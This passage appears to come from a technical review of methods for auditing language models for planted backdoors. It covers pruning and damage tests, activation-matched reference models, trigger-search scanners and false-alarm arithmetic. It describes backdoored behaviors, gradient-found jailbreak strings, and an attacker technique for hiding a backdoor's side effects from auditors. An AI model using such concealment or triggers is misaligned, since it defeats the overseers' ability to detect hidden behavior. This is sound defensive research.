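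The two behaviors should also match in confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 99% on one question and 60% on another. The right answer leads by 4.6 logits on the first question and 0.4 on the second. If damage reduces both leads by 1 logit, the first probability falls only to 97%, but the second falls to 36% and the answer changes. The second answer looks more fragile, although the damage reduced both leads equally.

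Finally, the auditor needs a threshold. A simple rule is to flag the suspect model if its D is lower than that of every clean model, where each clean model's D comes from comparing it with the others. With ten clean models, a clean suspect has a 1 in 11 chance of having the lowest D, so the false-alarm rate is about 9%. Lowering it to 1% takes 99 clean models. Testing more behaviors raises the overall rate. With a 1% rate for each, 20 independent tests produce at least one false alarm 18% of the time.

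### Why an unseen behavior has no damage curve

A backdoor's damage curve shows the attack's success rate at each level of damage, so measuring it requires prompts that contain the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has only ordinary prompts, on which the success rate starts near zero and normally stays there whether or not the model has a backdoor. Knowing what the planted output would look like doesn't solve this, because the undamaged model doesn't produce it on those prompts. Damage occasionally brings out a hidden behavior, as when noise restores a sandbagging model's performance, but the auditor will notice only if they are measuring that behavior.

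In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume what they consider a realistic defender, who has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for. The defender doesn't have the training data, the trigger or a trusted clean version, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender must at least know the attacker's goal, because models have many harmless behaviors that work like backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" switches the language of the answer. A search for any phrase that sharply changes a model's output would flag all of these behaviors.

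A damage test therefore works better for a suspected behavior than for an unknown one. One of the *ToxScreen* backdoors is triggered by topic, so the model writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerns him. An auditor who suspects this can produce the behavior with ordinary questions and plot its damage curve, but one who is looking for a bias against someone else would see nothing unusual.

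### A substitute for the clean model

An auditor may be able to build a reference model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and gives each prompt x a score:

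score(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn.

Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and near misses, which were close to the trigger but didn't set it off, scored 3.7 above it. For another research group's backdoor, which had a fixed trigger phrase, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. The near-miss scores matter because an auditor is more likely to have a prompt close to the trigger than the trigger itself.

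The test collection contained 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote them without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it to include a few groups on topics close to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection to have. The method would have less evidence to use if none of an auditor's prompts were close to the trigger.

The matched copy might also supply reference curves for a damage test, but similar activations don't guarantee similar damage tolerance. Identical outputs didn't guarantee it in Casper and colleagues' construction either. An auditor would first have to check that damage makes the copy and the suspect model lose their ordinary abilities at similar rates.

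### Pruning attention heads

Researchers have tried to prune backdoors out of language models both with and without a working trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* tests six ways of pruning attention heads without a working trigger. The experiments used BERT, which is small by today's standards, to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and a style like that of the Bible or poetry triggered the other.

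In the simplest strategy, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean data and measures how strongly the loss depends on each head's weights. They then prune the heads with the least effect, stopping before clean accuracy falls below 85%, and fine-tune the pruned model. Another strategy uses reinforcement learning to choose the heads. The table shows how often the model labeled negative sentences containing the trigger as positive.

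| Treatment | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |

Pruning did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but its best results were only 1.7 and 0.1 percentage points better than those from raising the learning rate, which varied by nearly 4 points between runs. Like fine-pruning, the procedure doesn't reveal whether the model had a backdoor.

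### Pruning neurons after finding a trigger

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) first search for a string that makes the model answer harmful requests. They start from three exclamation marks and repeatedly swap tokens, using gradients to make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones.

They then compare each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing the string with its average on harmless requests and on harmful requests without it. They flag a neuron if

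A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

where A_trig and A_normal are the two averages, both positive, and η and λ are thresholds. With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron that rises from 2 to 3.2 meets both conditions. In some weight matrices, they also flag neurons whose average changes sign by more than η. They do not delete the flagged neurons but multiply their weights by a small number. (The paper gives this number as 0.01 in its settings and 0.1 in a later experiment.)

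The experiments covered four backdoors in each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows average attack success. The ordinary pruning method was designed to make models smaller, and the safety fine-tuning used general examples of safe answers.

| Model | No defense | Ordinary pruning | Safety fine-tuning | Critical-neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 54.1% | 9.4% |
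| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 52.7% | under 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

The method changed about 0.1% of the neurons and, according to Li and colleagues, preserved about 97% of the models' ordinary performance. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it lowered attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%. For Qwen3, the paper's summary gives 0.01%, but its full results give 2.1%. But safety fine-tuning, which doesn't involve searching for a trigger, also reduced attack success to about 3% or less on three of the five models.

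Most of the strings the search found were gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, but they worked about as well. Suppressing the neurons they activated also disabled the original triggers, whose average attack success fell to 2.5%. So the strings and the triggers probably relied on some of the same neurons. But this doesn't show that the search had detected a backdoor, because clean models also have jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's refusals. An auditor would have to run the same search on clean models to find out how often it succeeds there. The search also kept only strings that achieved at least 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender wouldn't know.

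### Damage curves for language-model backdoors

*ToxScreen* includes the most direct test of whether backdoors are more fragile than general ability. Hughes and colleagues expected backdoors to be more fragile because a short fine-tuning run might create a narrow mechanism, while general skills have many routes through the model. They pruned attention heads, feed-forward layers or individual weights, then measured attack success and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

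For backdoors that disabled refusal, removing half the attention heads lowered attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers lowered it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. Hughes and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis. For backdoors that made answers negative in tone, the same kinds of pruning lowered attack success from 46% to about 26% and MMLU accuracy from 58% to about 44%. They consider the two declines comparable.

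The difference is smaller after correcting for guessing. Random answers score 25% on MMLU, so a fall from 58% to 44% leaves (44 − 25)/(58 − 25) ≈ 58% of the model's advantage over guessing. The tone backdoor kept about 57% of its original success. The refusal backdoor kept 48% of its original success after head pruning and 33% after layer pruning, so only layer pruning still gives a clear gap.

At 90% pruning, MMLU accuracy fell to chance, but the tone backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor can persist or grow stronger as the model deteriorates. Alternatively, the language model used for scoring may have labeled some of the damaged output as negative. Scoring untriggered answers at the same level of damage would help distinguish between the two explanations.

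As in image classifiers, backdoors can share parts of the model with ordinary behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies models of 1 to 24 billion parameters that had been given backdoors during pretraining, so that a trigger switched their output language. The attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally represent the output language. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups was between 0.18 and 0.43. If each group had ten heads, about three to six would be shared. In similar language-switching backdoors, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that the internal features that best detected a trigger did not necessarily control the response. A tester who ablated those features might see little change and wrongly conclude that the backdoor was robust.

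### When a low attack success rate is misleading

Attack success can fall without the model returning to normal. Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer every triggered question with "I can't help with that." If attacks are scored as successful only when the answer contains those exact words, a pruned model that answers "Sorry, that isn't possible" counts as cured, although it still refuses every triggered question. A model that produces nonsense also counts as cured.

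When Li and colleagues varied how strongly they suppressed the flagged neurons, near-total suppression gave the lowest attack success but sharply worsened programming, conversation and instruction-following. An auditor should therefore check whether the model, after suppression, answers both triggered and ordinary prompts as a clean model would.

A defender can also remove a backdoor without ever learning whether it existed. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted two backdoors of their own in a suspect model and trained it so that its internal responses to the two triggers became more similar. An existing, unknown backdoor often began to produce the planted backdoors' output. They then trained the model to answer their own triggers normally, which largely disabled the unknown backdoor as well. Average attack success fell to 4.4%, and clean accuracy stayed within half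 a percentage point of its original level. This could be a sensible precaution, but the defender treats every model the same way and does not learn which ones had a backdoor.

### Looking for the trigger instead

A scanner from Microsoft searches for the trigger by getting the model to output its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models often memorize poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 outputs with different sampling settings. It then collects text fragments that recur in these outputs and tests them as possible triggers.

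The scanner ranks the fragments by three effects. When a real trigger is present, the attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the trigger are low, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. It then compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten highest-ranked fragments.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

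Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behavior. This is true of the search, but the last step needs a way to score the answers that suits the planted behavior. They scored fixed outputs by the similarity between answers, and code with a program that detects security flaws. An auditor who had not thought to check for insecure code might find the right trigger but fail to recognize its effect.

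The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, since parts of it often activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs, may miss other types, and should be one part of a wider defense. The scanner also depends on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of this when they tried the scanner on a backdoored model of their own.

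*ToxScreen* tests trigger searches on a larger scale, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest search adds one candidate string at a time to about 150 prompts and measures how often the harmful behavior appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and among the top three in 17. Three gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger and produced general jailbreaks instead.

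The simple search had two advantages that an auditor would lack. The researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of about 24,000 random tokens, and they tried each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. High success rates also did not necessarily identify the planted trigger. In one Qwen3 model trained to label harmful prompts as safe when triggered, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect.

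Hughes and colleagues had some success in separating triggers from jailbreaks by measuring curvature. They calculate how strongly a small change to the input alters the way a model's refusal signal depends on its weights, then take the ratio

ρ = sensitivity with the candidate string / sensitivity without it

Planted triggers usually lowered this ratio more than jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a search using curvature recovered 42% of the planted triggers. The curvature method is the closest of these to a damage test because it measures sensitivity to small weight changes, but it still requires candidate triggers to compare.

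### How realistic planted backdoors are

The companion post also questions whether such models are good stand-ins for a serious attack. A backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit, and many of the *ToxScreen* models might not. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of clean models with otherwise similar fine-tuning. Hughes and colleagues also found them much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. A damage test or any other detector might therefore respond to the side effects of crude fine-tuning instead of the backdoor.

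An attacker can try to remove those side effects. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to learn the backdoor while matching the original model's activations and outputs on clean inputs. For backdoors that made answers negative, attack success averaged 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the training had ruined. The method mostly failed for refusal backdoors, whose success averaged about 9%, compared with 39% in similar models trained without the extra constraint. An auditor can't assume that a backdoor will leave visible damage, but hiding the damage may weaken the backdoor.

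Realistic triggers may also be harder to specify. Hughes and colleagues note that models are getting better at recognizing their situation, which could let a trigger depend on circumstances instead of a particular phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger defined by meaning, such as a prompt stating that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

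### False alarms and cost

Rare backdoors cause the same problem in testing whole models as rare triggers do in screening inputs: most alarms can be false. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and that a test detects 90% of backdoored models and falsely flags 10% of clean ones. It flags 9 of the 10 backdoored models and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so the share of correct flags is

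9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the test would flag about 10 clean models, and nearly half the flags would be correct. Repeating the original test on the 108 flagged models would give a similar improvement only if the errors in the two runs were independent. A clean model that is unusually fragile because of its training would probably be flagged both times.

Reducing false alarms takes more computation because it requires more reference models. An auditor who tests 20 behaviors with 200 prompts each, at ten levels of damage and with ten random placements per level, needs 400,000 answers from one model. Under the simple threshold rule, a 1% false-alarm rate also requires testing 99 clean models, which brings the total to 40 million answers.

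Trigger searches vary just as widely in how much compute they need. The simple *ToxScreen* search needs about 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million answers per model, and trying every three-token combination from a vocabulary of 32,000 would multiply the number of candidates by more than a billion. Microsoft's scanner starts with 510 outputs, then scores a much smaller set of candidates without calculating gradients. A competing scanner, whose running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, did not finish within 24 hours on models of 270 million parameters. The activation-matching method takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

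Obtaining clean reference models can take more resources than running the tests. Hughes and colleagues could train a clean control for every configuration because their fine-tuning datasets contained fewer than 3,000 examples. If the suspicious data might have entered during pretraining, producing a matching clean model would require repeating the pretraining. Most auditors would have to use related public models instead, which differ in other aspects of their training and may not be clean.
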